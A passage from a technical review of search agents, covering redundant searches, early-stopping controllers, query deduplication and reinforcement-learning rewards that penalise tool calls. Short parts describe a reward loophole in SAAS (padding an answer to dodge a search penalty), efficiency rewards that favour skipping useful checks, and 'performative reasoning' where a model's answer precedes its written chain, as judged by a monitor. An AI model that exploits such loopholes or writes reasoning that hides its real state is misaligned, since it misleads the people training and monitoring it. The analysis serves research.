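Across the six agents, those that searched more tended to be less accurate (rank correlation −0.77). GLM 5.1 was the most accurate and searched the least, while gpt-oss-120b was the least accurate and searched the most. The gap between them was even wider in turns (10.6 for GLM 5.1 and 31.8 for gpt-oss-120b), because GLM 5.1 often sent several queries at once. Accuracy correlated closely with the share of relevant documents found in the first 25 episodes (0.99), but only weakly with the final size of the context (0.16).

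Six agents are too few to establish a general rule. If accuracy and searching were unrelated, a rank correlation at least as strong as −0.77, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten. The correlation with evidence stayed at or above 0.96 when Liu and Zhu resampled the questions and left out one agent at a time, but these checks don't show how other agents would behave.

Comparing agents on the same question is more informative because it removes differences in difficulty. On 366 questions, some agents found gold evidence and others did not. The agents that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. When agents disagreed about the answer, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average.

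Experimental evidence also suggests that the documents matter. *BrowseComp-Plus* reports that GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly when given all the relevant documents for each question, but only 35.4% when it had to find them itself using the same search model as in Liu and Zhu's study.

However, whether an agent finds the evidence may depend on what it already knows. Gold documents contain the answer, so an agent that suspects the answer can search for it by name. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in agents' queries first appeared and found that agents based their searches mainly on their own hypotheses, not on leads in the results. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate skill in writing queries from prior knowledge.

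A repeat of the study on the open web used four of the agents and 200 questions from BrowseComp, the benchmark from which *BrowseComp-Plus* was built. GLM 5.1 again had the highest accuracy (64.0%) and made the fewest calls, about 65 per question. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 81 and scored 61.5%. Accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of questions for which the agent gathered enough evidence, and at 0.12 with the number of calls. The open web has no relevance labels, so a model judge decided whether the evidence was enough. An agent with enough evidence should usually answer correctly, so a strong correlation with accuracy is partly expected.

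#### Long runs as a symptom

A hard question or a poor first guess can cause both a long run and a wrong answer, so these comparisons don't show that longer searching makes answers worse. In 48% to 64% of wrong runs, the agent never found a gold document. Liu and Zhu describe its continued searching in those runs as rational, since it still lacked the answer.

When researchers raise the effort of a single model, searching and accuracy increase together. *BrowseComp-Plus* tested gpt-oss-120b at three reasoning settings.

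| Reasoning setting | Average searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.2 | 24.9% |
| Medium | 9.6 | 37.6% |
| High | 18.4 | 42.9% |

The higher settings also make the model think for longer, so the extra searches may not account for the whole gain. Accuracy rose by 12.7 percentage points with the first increase of about seven searches, but by only 5.3 points with the next increase of about nine. In Liu and Zhu's set-up, the same model averaged 32 searches and scored 38.0%, but differences in tools and instructions may explain the lower score.

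### What counting documents misses

Ruling out a wrong answer does not make a search productive under this count. In one question from Liu and Zhu's study, the models had to identify a US state from clues and name its official bird. Kimi K2.6 tested candidate states and their capitals against the clues and reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird after 37 searches. GLM 5.1 made 38 searches, misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi's searches on the wrong states narrowed the choice, but they would count as unproductive unless they happened to return a labelled document.

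The same label would apply to much less useful searches. In a run from *SearchAtlas*, an agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars, then kept collecting facts about him even though some of its results contradicted the question. The count cannot distinguish fixating on a wrong candidate from systematically ruling candidates out.

The count may miss the bridge documents that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe, which help an agent continue its search. A method that works backwards from the answer might credit them. The count also misses confirmation from unlabelled sources. If annotators had marked an official biography as the source for Lingle's party and the agent found a newspaper profile instead, step 3 would be counted as unproductive even though it supplied the answer.

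Counting evidence by document also ignores how much of each document the agent has read. Suppose a search returns the opening of a long page, and the agent opens the full page only after its next search. The later episode adds no new document, but the agent may first see the answer then. Being able to open whole documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on *BrowseComp-Plus* from 35.4% to 43.6%.

These gaps make searching look more wasteful than it was, but duplicates among the gold documents make it look less wasteful. *Harness-1* (2026), which filters near-identical documents from an agent's results, found pairs of these among the gold documents, such as a press release and an article quoting it. Turning the filter off raised the measured share of gold evidence by a relative 4.6%, mostly because the agent got credit for both copies. An episode that finds the second copy would count as productive,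 although the copy may contain nothing new to the agent.

### Stopping the search earlier

If agents find most of their evidence early, limiting the number of searches should reduce accuracy only slightly. Liu and Zhu estimate that stopping after 20 episodes would preserve 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy. They count a correct run as preserved if it had found at least one gold document by then, or if it never found any.

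This assumes, as they note, that the agent would have given the same answer at episode 20. It might not have, because one gold document may be insufficient or the agent may not yet have recognized its importance. The estimate could also be too low for some agents, because it considers only runs that ended correctly. A limit might make some of Tongyi DeepResearch's failed runs succeed by forcing it to answer before its context was full. The savings would also vary between agents. Most of GLM 5.1's runs already end before the limit, whereas the median run of gpt-oss-120b would lose 13 of its 33 searches.

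*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) tested early stopping on Search-R1, with HotpotQA questions and at most four searches. In a sample of 200 questions, 27.3% of searches took place when the model would already have answered correctly if forced to answer. Stopping at the ideal point would have removed 25% of the searches without changing the number of correct answers. Luo then trained a small model to decide when to stop and tested it on 800 other questions. It removed only 3.7% of searches, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. In 27 of its 69 early stops, the forced answer at that point was wrong. Unnecessary searches are therefore much harder to recognize during a run than afterward.

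Agents may also recognize useless results and continue searching anyway. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replaced search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. When asked, the agents judged 97% to 100% of these results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents chose to answer instead of searching again on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it answered 114 correctly.

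This result weakens the idea that long, fruitless searches are simply rational. But the questions came from HotpotQA, which models can often answer from memory, and the search tool had failed completely. Instructions were also a poor substitute for the forced stop. When told how many actions they had, the smaller models tended to wait until the last one to answer, and doubling the limit roughly doubled their tool calls without improving their answers.

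A more flexible controller, designed by Soudani and colleagues, worked better on hard questions. It tracks how many of the question's conditions the agent has covered, how many of the latest documents are new, and how much each query differs from the previous query and the original question. It then lets the agent continue, redirects it or stops it. On *BrowseComp-Plus*, it removed an average of 14 searches per question and raised accuracy by an average of 3%. So shorter runs aren't necessarily less accurate, although the controller's redirections may explain much of the improvement.

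### Removing documents already seen

Another approach lets the agent search freely but changes the results it receives. In *Test-Time Strategies for More Efficient and Accurate Agentic RAG*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced every document that Search-R1 had already seen with the next-best unseen one. In the Hawaii run, the reworded search at step 2 would then return a new document instead of the passage naming Lingle. The new document might give her party, making step 3 unnecessary, or it might be irrelevant.

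The researchers also tried having GPT-4.1-mini extract useful facts from each set of results and add them to running notes. They tested both changes on 500 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

| Change to Search-R1 | Exact-match accuracy | Average searches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 2.39 |
| Seen documents replaced | 47.8% | 2.50 |
| Running notes | 49.0% | 2.14 |
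| Both | 48.0% | 2.15 |

Replacing seen documents made each search less repetitive but slightly increased the number of searches. The agent answered seven more questions correctly, which could be due to chance. The notes did reduce searching, but they require an extra call to another model after every search, so the total cost may not fall. The improvement may also be partly because GPT-4.1-mini is a better reader than the 7-billion-parameter agent.

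Hiding whole documents has a further risk, because a page can contain a new fact even if the agent has seen another part of it. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing short passages. It replaces a repeated passage with a brief reference to the earlier one and shows new passages from the same page in full. It never edits earlier results, so it does not invalidate the provider's cache. CORE was more accurate than two other open-source search systems with each of three models on three benchmarks. However, it also changes how the search tool selects passages, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing repeats.

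### Replacing repeated queries

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DetouR*, intervene before the search takes place. Their software compares each query with all earlier ones, ignoring common words, and flags it if

(number of words in both queries) / (number of words in either query) ≥ 0.8

In tests of four agents, each built on a 7-billion-parameter model, such near-repeats made up 28% of follow-up searches on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22% on HotpotQA. Over 80% of the passages they returned had already appeared. Near-repeats found an average of 0.01 new gold pages each, while other follow-up searches found 0.20 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.11 on HotpotQA.

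DetouR replaces a flagged query with a search for a page linked from earlier results. In one example, the agent had to find where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. Its first search returned her page, which links to Thomas Lincoln, but the agent looked into another person and began to repeat itself. DetouR replaced the repeated query with one for Thomas Lincoln. A small ranking program chooses which link to follow, so the replacement needs no extra search or call to a language model.

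A second component chooses the ten passages given to the model that writes the answer. Some common ways of merging results favour passages that appear in several searches, so repeated queries push out evidence that only one search found. For one agent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of questions with all the gold evidence among the ten passages fell by 10.9 percentage points as the agent kept searching. Removing the results of near-repeat queries reduced the fall to 0.3 points. DetouR instead favours passages linked to pages that the question names.

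| Average exact-match accuracy | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 31.6% | 40.6% |
| With replaced queries | 32.4% | 40.9% |
| With the new choice of passages | 34.1% | 41.4% |
| With both | 35.6% | 42.0% |

Replacing queries alone achieved little, partly because the new evidence often did not reach the final ten passages. Even with both components, replacing queries had limited benefit because in about 80% of flagged cases, none of the available links led to a new gold page. These figures come from recorded runs, in which the agent could not react to what a replaced query found. In live runs, the gains from both components together were almost the same, at 3.9 and 1.4 points.

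DetouR makes better use of searches but hardly reduces their number. The share of near-repeats may also be unusually high because two of the four agents had to make five follow-up searches on every question. Under its own stopping rule, one of these two would have answered right after the first search on 80.5% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 94.3% of HotpotQA questions. Its accuracy would have been 5.9 and 8.5 points lower, respectively, so the longer runs were worthwhile despite the repetition.

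Word overlap is an imperfect sign of a repeated search. If the agent in the Hawaii run searched for "6th governor of Hawaii" and then "sixth governor of Hawaii", the queries would share two of four distinct words, and their score of 0.5 would not trigger a replacement. Two nine-word queries that differ only in a name or a year would score 0.8, even though they may be searches for different facts. DetouR also depends on links between pages, which live search results often lack. In a trial of three agents using live web search on 200 questions from each benchmark, DetouR raised average accuracy by 1.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.2 points on HotpotQA, and neither gain was statistically significant.

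## Training search agents to skip redundant steps

Training can change what a search agent chooses to do, whereas filters and stopping rules correct it while it runs. Developers train most search agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each question several times, software scores the runs, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring runs more likely. The usual score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

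Tang and colleagues tracked an agent as it learned from an outcome reward. By training step 50, it searched on almost every question. The share of its searches made after it already had enough evidence also kept rising, to about half. But some of the growth in searching is useful. In the experiments for *CRISP*, outcome-based training raised an agent's average number of turns on BrowseComp from 11.5 to 31.0 and its accuracy from 17.6% to 36.2%. Agents learn to search because searching helps, but an outcome reward does little to discourage searches that no longer help.

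### A theorem about rewards that ignore length

Zhai and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that overthinking is the best strategy under any reward that ignores length, whatever the model, data or training algorithm. In their mathematical model, a problem requires K successful advances. At each step, the reasoning model does one of three things:

- it tries to advance, which succeeds with probability p;
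- it idles, for example by restating or rechecking something, which contributes nothing; or
- it stops and answers.

If T is the number of steps before it stops, the training objective is

J = P(at least K successes) − λ · E[T]

where E[T] is the average number of steps and λ is the penalty for each one. An outcome reward sets λ to 0. The theorem is that no strategy with a finite average length is then optimal.

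The proof starts from any strategy that stops after a finite number of steps on average. If it makes M attempts to advance, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^M, so it sometimes stops without the answer. Zhai and colleagues then change the strategy to keep trying until it has K successes instead of stopping with fewer. The changed strategy always succeeds eventually, so the original was not optimal.

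This argument has a gap. The changed strategy has to count its successes, but a strategy that can do this can stop at the Kth success, which takes K/p attempts on average. Such a strategy always succeeds with a finite average length, which contradicts the theorem. The proof doesn't cover this case because it treats the number of attempts as independent of which ones succeeded. The theorem must therefore also assume that the model can't detect whether it has solved the problem. Another attempt can then only help, although a model that never stopped would never give an answer.

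Real agents fall between these cases. An agent can recognize that it has the answer after reading that Linda Lingle is a Republican, but often cannot when it has a plausible candidate for a question with ten obscure clues.

The theorem also explains extra attempts better than it explains repetition. An idle step, such as the duplicate search in step 2 of the Hawaii run, leaves the outcome unchanged, so an outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages it.

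#### Length limits and harmful steps

The theorem assumes that the model can continue forever. With a limit of B steps, a model that cannot recognize success should use all B. Zhai and colleagues suggest that real chains are finite because of context limits, but their own data fit this explanation poorly. About half of DeepSeek-R1's responses on MATH-500 were shorter than 500 words, although the limit was 8,192 tokens. For a search agent, a limit also makes the outcome reward somewhat sensitive to length, because a run that reaches the limit without an answer receives no reward.

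The theorem also assumes that the model never loses progress, but real models sometimes abandon correct answers. Suppose a problem needs one success, each attempt has a 50% chance, and every step after the success carries a 2% risk that the model permanently drops the answer. The chance of ending with the correct answer peaks at 90.9% after five attempts and falls to 69.5% after twenty. Rewarding only the outcome would then favour a short run.

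So the theorem does not show that overthinking is inevitable, but it is still true that an outcome reward gives the same score to a five-step run and a fifty-step run if both end correctly.

### How a length penalty changes the best strategy

Zhai and colleagues recommend adding a length penalty (λ > 0). Suppose the same problem carries no risk of losing the answer, and the model cannot recognize success. Its nth attempt adds 1/2ⁿ to the chance of success, so the attempt is worth making only if 1/2ⁿ exceeds λ.

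| Penalty per step | Best number of attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 0.01 | 6 | 98.4% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 93.8% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 75.0% |

Every reduction in length lowers accuracy. A model that does recognize success needs two attempts on average and loses no accuracy under any of these penalties. Even a tiny penalty makes idle steps a mistake for that model.

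A penalty can still make such a model give up on hard questions. A question that needs K successes takes K/p attempts on average, so it is worth starting only if λK/p is less than 1. With p at 0.5 and λ at 0.05, the model should refuse any question that needs ten or more successes, even though it could answer all of them.

Zhai and colleagues mention two other remedies: a length budget that grows with the difficulty of the question, and a reward for each verified advance. Both require some way to tell necessary steps from unnecessary ones.

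### Charging for every tool call

*OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for reaching a correct answer with fewer tool calls. It multiplies the reward for correctness by an efficiency term, so a wrong answer earns nothing however few calls it took. One version uses GRPO, a training algorithm that scores each run relative to the others in a group of runs on the same question. This version measures efficiency against the fewest calls in any correct run in the group.

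*CARE-PO* (2026), which proposes another way to control tool use, notes that this standard drifts as the agent changes. The standard can also be too lenient or too strict. If every correct run contains the same duplicate search, the minimum includes the duplicate. If one run guesses correctly after a single search, the method treats runs in which the agent looked for evidence as wasteful.

*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes OTC as reducing redundant calls without sacrificing correctness, but other tests have given conflicting results. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC lost accuracy on mathematics problems, by 14.2% in one case. That comparison favours AdaTIR's own method, and the conditions were not quite equal, since OTC was allowed three tool calls per problem and AdaTIR only one. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), where a model checks scientific claims against figures and tables,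 adding OTC's efficiency term raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 percentage points on two benchmarks and cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per question. The penalty probably suppresses little evidence when a task needs only about one call.

Penalties on search have done more harm. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty for searches, the agent's accuracy fell below that of an agent with an outcome reward, and training collapsed around step 250 as the agent cut back even on necessary searches. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about images, found that cutting the reward by 10% for any run that used a tool made the agent search too little on hard questions. When given a bonus for any tool call instead, the agent searched on nearly every question. According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), a strong penalty early in training can also discourage an agent from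 trying a tool before it has learned when the tool helps.

### Rewarding the share of good steps

Wu and colleagues designed HiPRAG to judge each step before rewarding it. The agent has to write every step in a marked block that contains its reasoning, a query and results if it searched, and a conclusion. Software can then separate the steps without interpreting the text.

HiPRAG checks each search with its standalone version of the memory test, in which GPT-4.1 mini compares the agent's answers with and without the results. For each step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks whether the facts are correct and the conclusion follows from them. If not, the step counts as under-search. All other steps are good. The reward is

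R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4 · A · F · (good steps / all steps)

where A is 1 for a correct answer and F is 1 for the correct format, and each is otherwise 0. A correct, well-formatted run therefore earns between 1 and 1.4.

Suppose an agent that knows nothing about Hawaii's governors produces the usual six-step run. It can't answer any of the five queries without searching, so none of its searches counts as over-search, and the final review contains no error. The run earns the full reward of 1.4 despite the duplicate and the search on Abercrombie. An agent that already knew every fact would earn only about 1.07 for the same run, because all five searches would be over-search. HiPRAG therefore teaches an agent to use what it already knows, but not to avoid repeating itself.

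The table shows average results over seven benchmarks for agents with and without the bonus for good steps. An answer counts as accurate if the correct answer appears anywhere in it.

| Agent and bonus | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, no bonus | 61.2% | 5.2% | 43.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, full bonus | 67.2% | 2.3% | 32.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, no bonus | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
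| 3 billion parameters, over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| 3 billion parameters, full bonus | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the bonus for avoiding under-search, which discourages false claims from memory. It accounts for 4.0 of the smaller agent's 4.8 points. The bonus for avoiding over-search slightly lowered accuracy when used alone. The over-search figures for the agent trained with only that bonus need checking, because they are identical to those for the full bonus on all seven benchmarks, which is very unlikely for two separately trained agents.

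A 3-billion-parameter agent trained with HiPRAG averaged 1.75 searches per question, compared with 2.45 for one trained with Search-R1. Running the detectors took 13% of the training time. The 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy also depended on the weight of the bonus. Changing the weight from 0.4 to 0.2 lowered accuracy to 59.6%, and raising it to 0.6 gave 62.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a large bonus encourages short, cautious plans and makes the agent less willing to add a step that might correct an error.

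### Comparing runs with and without search

Tang and colleagues judge whether the whole question needs a search. In their method, SAAS, the agent attempts each training question four times with the search tool and four times without it. They use the results to sort the questions into three groups.

| Result | Label | Adjustment to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the four runs without search are correct | No search needed | −0.05 for every search |
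| No run without search is correct, but at least one with search is | Search needed | −0.05 for each search beyond the fewest in a correct run |
| Anything else | Undetermined | None |

The agent repeats this comparison throughout training, so the labels change as it learns. The penalty applies only to runs whose answers match the correct answer exactly. Other runs earn partial credit for overlapping words, which leaves a small loophole. An agent that has made five unnecessary searches earns 0.75 for an exact answer, but if the correct answer has three words, it would avoid the penalty and earn 0.86 by adding a wrong fourth word. The paper does not report whether agents learned to do this.

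Suppose the Hawaii question needs a search and the shortest correct run made two. The run with five searches would lose 0.15. That penalty is appropriate for the duplicate search and the search on Abercrombie, but it also applies to the check on the climate bills. If another run correctly guessed "Republican" after one search, the standard would fall to one search, and even the direct two-search route would lose 0.05.

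Training has two stages. In the first, the agent learns from answer quality alone. The second adds search penalties once performance on validation questions stops improving. The number of searches then drops from about 2.0 per question to below 1.0, without the collapse that the fixed penalty caused. Delaying the penalties improved accuracy. When the researchers applied them from the start, a 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.95 searches and 40.9% accuracy, compared with 1.13 searches and 45.8% for the full method. With labels fixed before training, accuracy was 42.8%.

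| Model | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, outcome reward | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |

SAAS removed between 43% and 67% of searches and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The losses were larger on questions that combine several facts, although Tang and colleagues describe accuracy as maintained. With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, while it barely changed on the three single-fact benchmarks. The agent averaged only 1.30 searches on MuSiQue, where every question requires at least two hops. It may have answered the remaining hops from memory, but the paper doesn't report an under-search rate, which would show how often the agent skipped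 a search it needed.

### Finding the steps that supplied the evidence

*CRISP* trains a separate model to recognize which tool calls supplied evidence for the answer. It then rewards the agent more when a larger share of its calls supplied such evidence.

#### Labelling backwards from the answer

A large model, Qwen3.5-397B, first labels finished runs. It starts with the last tool call and works back to the first. At each step it sees the question, the final answer, the step itself, the agent's next thought and the later steps that it has already accepted as critical. A step is critical if it meets two conditions:

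- it contains evidence for the answer, or a specific pointer such as a web address or a name that directly gives a later step access to that evidence; and
- no accepted later step supplies the same thing more directly or completely.

The instructions exclude steps that only rule out a wrong answer, end in an error or help the agent plan a query.

In the Hawaii run, the model would work backwards and drop step 5 first, because knowing Abercrombie's party does not help support the answer. It would keep step 4 as evidence for a condition in the question, step 3 for Lingle's party and step 2 for her name. It would then drop step 1, because step 2 already supplies her name. Counting new documents from step 1 onwards keeps step 1 and drops step 2 instead, which is more useful for training an agent.

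#### The recognizer

Labelling backwards requires one call to the large model per step, which is too slow for training. The researchers therefore trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the labels after reading the whole run once.

They tested the recognizer on correct runs from *BrowseComp-Plus*, where the gold evidence documents are known. The steps it kept included every gold document in 85.6% of runs, compared with 83.5% for the large model. Of the steps the recognizer kept, 98.5% contained at least one gold document. In a separate comparison, labelling backwards preserved all the gold evidence in 80.3% of runs, compared with 72.9% when the large model labelled a whole run at once. Before its training, the smaller model produced a usable list of critical steps for only 38.7% of runs.

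These scores show that the recognizer finds evidence, but they don't measure whether it detects duplicates, because keeping two steps with the same gold document would not lower any score.

#### The reward

Let K be the number of critical tool calls in a run and T the number of others. A correct answer earns

R = 1 + 0.1 · K / (K + 0.7T)

and a wrong answer earns 0. In the Hawaii run, K is 3 and T is 2, so the efficiency term is 3 / (3 + 1.4) = 0.68 and the reward is 1.068. Without the two redundant searches, it would be 1.1.

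The reward depends only on the number of critical steps, so it isn't affected when backward labelling drops the wrong duplicate. But the reward also doesn't identify which steps to avoid, so the agent has to learn this by comparing whole runs. The standard form of GRPO also rescales the differences in reward within a group of runs, so when all eight runs on a question are correct, the efficiency term determines the entire update despite its small weight.

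#### Results

The researchers trained the same starting model with three different rewards. They tested the agents on BrowseComp and on HLE-Verified, a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions from many fields.

| Reward | BrowseComp accuracy | BrowseComp turns | HLE-Verified accuracy | HLE-Verified turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 36.2% | 31.0 | 33.0% | 9.9 |
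| OTC | 29.4% | 21.2 | 31.9% | 4.6 |
| *CRISP* | 35.7% | 26.3 | 33.4% | 6.6 |

*CRISP* cut turns by 15% on BrowseComp and by a third on HLE-Verified, with almost no change in accuracy. OTC cut more turns on both benchmarks but lost 6.8 points on BrowseComp. On HLE-Verified, it used less than half as many turns as the agent trained with the outcome reward and scored only 1.1 points lower, which some users would consider a good trade. As in the tests on scientific claims, a uniform penalty did less harm where runs were short.

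The test sets had only about 260 and 440 questions. The choice of questions alone gives each BrowseComp accuracy a margin of error of almost six percentage points. Comparisons between agents are more reliable than this suggests, because every agent answered the same questions and each accuracy is an average of three runs. Still, the small differences between *CRISP* and the outcome reward could easily be due to chance.

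It is also unclear how much of *CRISP*'s advantage over OTC comes from recognizing critical steps. OTC multiplies the whole reward by its efficiency term, while *CRISP* adds at most 0.1, so the methods differ both in which extra calls they penalize and in how strongly. Comparing *CRISP* with a uniform penalty weighted at 0.1 would separate these effects, but the paper does not include this comparison.

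The agent's behaviour gives some evidence that it learned to choose its steps better. On BrowseComp, it made 5.5 fewer searches per question but opened 0.8 more pages, so it did not simply learn to avoid tools. In correct runs, the share of calls that the recognizer labelled critical rose from 34% to 41% on BrowseComp and from 42% to 53% on HLE-Verified. This measure is partly circular, because the agent was trained to meet the same recognizer's criteria. The recognizer still labelled more than half of the calls in correct BrowseComp runs redundant.

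The runs also stayed short after the researchers removed the efficiency term and continued training on HLE-Verified with the outcome reward alone. The agent averaged 6.4 turns and 33.7% accuracy, compared with 10.2 turns and 33.6% for an agent never trained with the efficiency term. This fits the weaker reading of Zhai and colleagues' theorem, in which an outcome reward permits long runs but does not necessarily push an agent towards them.

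#### Continuing from selected steps

To test whether the recognizer's labels matter to an agent, the researchers took 100 HLE-Verified runs by the agent trained with the outcome reward. They removed the final answer from each run and let the agent continue, with its tools, from different parts of the record.

| Steps kept | Accuracy | Total turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 36% | 10.5 |
| All | 35% | 11.1 |
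| Critical only | 33% | 8.1 |
| Redundant only | 27% | 11.7 |

Unlike most deletion studies, this one includes a control in which the run is restarted with nothing deleted. Accuracy changed by only one point in that control, so restarting did little damage by itself. But with 100 examples, each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the difference between 33% and 27% could be due to chance.

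The turn counts differ more. An agent with only the critical steps finished in 3.5 fewer turns than one with only the redundant steps, which apparently had to search for the evidence again. Part of this difference arises because the totals include the steps the researchers kept, and most runs have more redundant steps than critical ones. If 42% of the steps were critical, as in correct runs on this benchmark, the different starting lengths would account for about half of the gap.

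### Agents that stop too soon

HiPRAG, SAAS and *CRISP* all withhold their efficiency rewards from wrong answers, so an agent can't earn them by answering quickly but incorrectly. It can still earn more by skipping a useful search. Suppose SAAS labels a question as needing no search, and the agent answers it correctly 90% of the time from memory and 94% of the time after one search. A correct answer earns 1 without the search and 0.95 with it, so the average reward is 0.90 without the search and 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893 with it. Training therefore favours the less accurate choice. The search would have to raise accuracy above 94.7% to increase the average reward.

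*CRISP* penalizes a check less. A correct run with three critical steps earns a reward of 1.1, and adding one non-critical step reduces this to 1.081, so the extra step is worthwhile if it raises accuracy from 90% to at least 91.6%. But it labels a search as redundant whenever the search rules out a wrong candidate, even when elimination was the only practical way to find the answer.

Accuracy and the number of search calls alone can't show whether an agent has learned to judge its evidence. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments with useless search results, Qwen2.5-7B outperformed a rule that forced it to stop after a run of useless results, because it stopped early regardless of what the results contained. An agent trained to search less could look efficient for the same reason, especially on benchmarks where it can often answer from memory.

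Some researchers have the opposite concern and reward longer searches. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a training method for agents that search by keyword, adds

min(0.005N, 0.15) × answer reward

for a run with N tool calls. The bonus grows until the 30th call, and a run with no reward for its answer receives none. The reason for the bonus is that an agent may have to try several wordings before a keyword search finds the right document. But a duplicate search earns as much as a useful one. *SearchArt* (2026) penalizes runs that are very short or very long and treats all lengths in between alike, so redundant steps cost nothing within that range. Whether an agent needs encouragement or restraint depends on how much it already searches and how easily its search tool finds the evidence.

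### Errors in the detectors

An agent trained on a detector's feedback also learns from the detector's mistakes. Wu and colleagues checked HiPRAG's detectors by hand on 200 runs and found them 98.3% accurate for over-search and 95.6% for under-search. The over-search figure is less impressive than it looks, because the trained agents over-searched on only 2% to 6% of searches. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right about 95% of the time.

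Errors in detecting under-search did more harm than errors in detecting over-search. When the researchers replaced both judges with 4-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the under-search task fell to 92.5%. The resulting agent's under-search rate rose from 38.1% to 42.4%, and its answers became slightly less accurate. Its over-search rate did not change. When the detector misses a false claim, the agent learns to trust its memory when it should search, whereas a mistake about over-search usually adds or removes only one query.

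Agents can also do well on a detector's narrow test and badly on a broader one. HiPRAG tests each query separately and doesn't test whether the agent could have answered the original question without searching. Tang and colleagues tested this and found that a 7-billion-parameter HiPRAG agent searched on 100% of the questions it could answer from memory. Their own agent did so on 46%, but they had trained it on much the same test.

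### Results under tight limits

Savings measured under a low limit on turns may not hold under a higher one. Tang and colleagues allowed at most five searches per question. *CRISP* limits runs to 60 turns on BrowseComp and 100 on HLE-Verified, citing the cost and delay of longer runs.

The turn limit on BrowseComp was low enough to affect the results. Running out of turns was the most common reason for an agent to give no valid answer, and *CRISP* reduced the total number of runs without a valid answer by about a fifth. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from finishing in time. With a higher limit, the agent trained with the outcome reward might complete more of its runs and become more accurate than *CRISP*.

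Results from other models suggest that the turn limit could have a large effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 35.6% on BrowseComp in the *CRISP* set-up, but its developers report 53.5% with up to 500 turns and a context about four times as long. WebSailor-V2 scored 20.2% with 60 turns and 35.3% in its developers' test with 100. The set-ups may differ in other ways, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the turn limit alone. Testing the three trained agents at several limits would show whether *CRISP* removes searches that an agent never needs or only those that it has no room for within 60 turns.

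## How removing steps affects faithfulness and interpretability

An agent that skips wasted steps leaves a shorter record of its work, which is easier to read. Whether the record is also a more faithful account of how the agent reached its answer depends on which steps are missing and how the developers removed them. It may seem more faithful because less of it is padding.

### Causing, supporting and explaining an answer

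A written step can help cause an answer, support the answer by giving someone who doubts it a reason to accept it, and be easy for a person to follow. These are three different properties. Faithfulness concerns causes, so a chain is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer.

Step 4 of the Hawaii trajectory, the search for Linda Lingle's climate bills, supports the answer even though it did not affect it. The agent would have answered "Republican" without the search. But the question asks about a governor who passed global-warming bills, and no other step provides evidence that Lingle meets that condition. A reader needs step 4 to check whether the agent found the right governor.

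Similarly, if an agent already remembered Lingle's party, step 3 supports the answer without having caused it. Conversely, if a user mentions that Lingle was "surely a Republican" and the agent goes along, the remark causes the answer but is poor evidence for it. Even a chain that contains every cause and every reason can be too long or disordered for anyone to follow.

Removing steps can therefore improve one property while worsening another. Cutting the Hawaii run to steps 1 and 3 keeps the searches that led to the answer and makes the run easy to read, but leaves a condition of the question unsupported.

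### Truncation as a test of faithfulness

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) uses truncation to test whether models rely on their written reasoning. The procedure is the same as for measuring redundancy, except that the forced answer is compared with the model's own final answer, correct or not. If cutting the chain changes the answer, the missing reasoning affected it. If the answer is the same wherever the chain stops, the model may have reached it before writing the reasoning.

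*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers with two other ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its chain. One was a probe, a small program trained to read the answer from the model's internal activations. The other was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text and named an answer only if the chain appeared to have settled on one. When the probe already predicts the final answer and the monitor cannot, the model favours an answer that its text has not yet revealed. The researchers call this performative reasoning.

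They measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the chain, then took the difference between the monitor's rate and those of the other two. A difference near zero means the text and the model's internal state progressed together.

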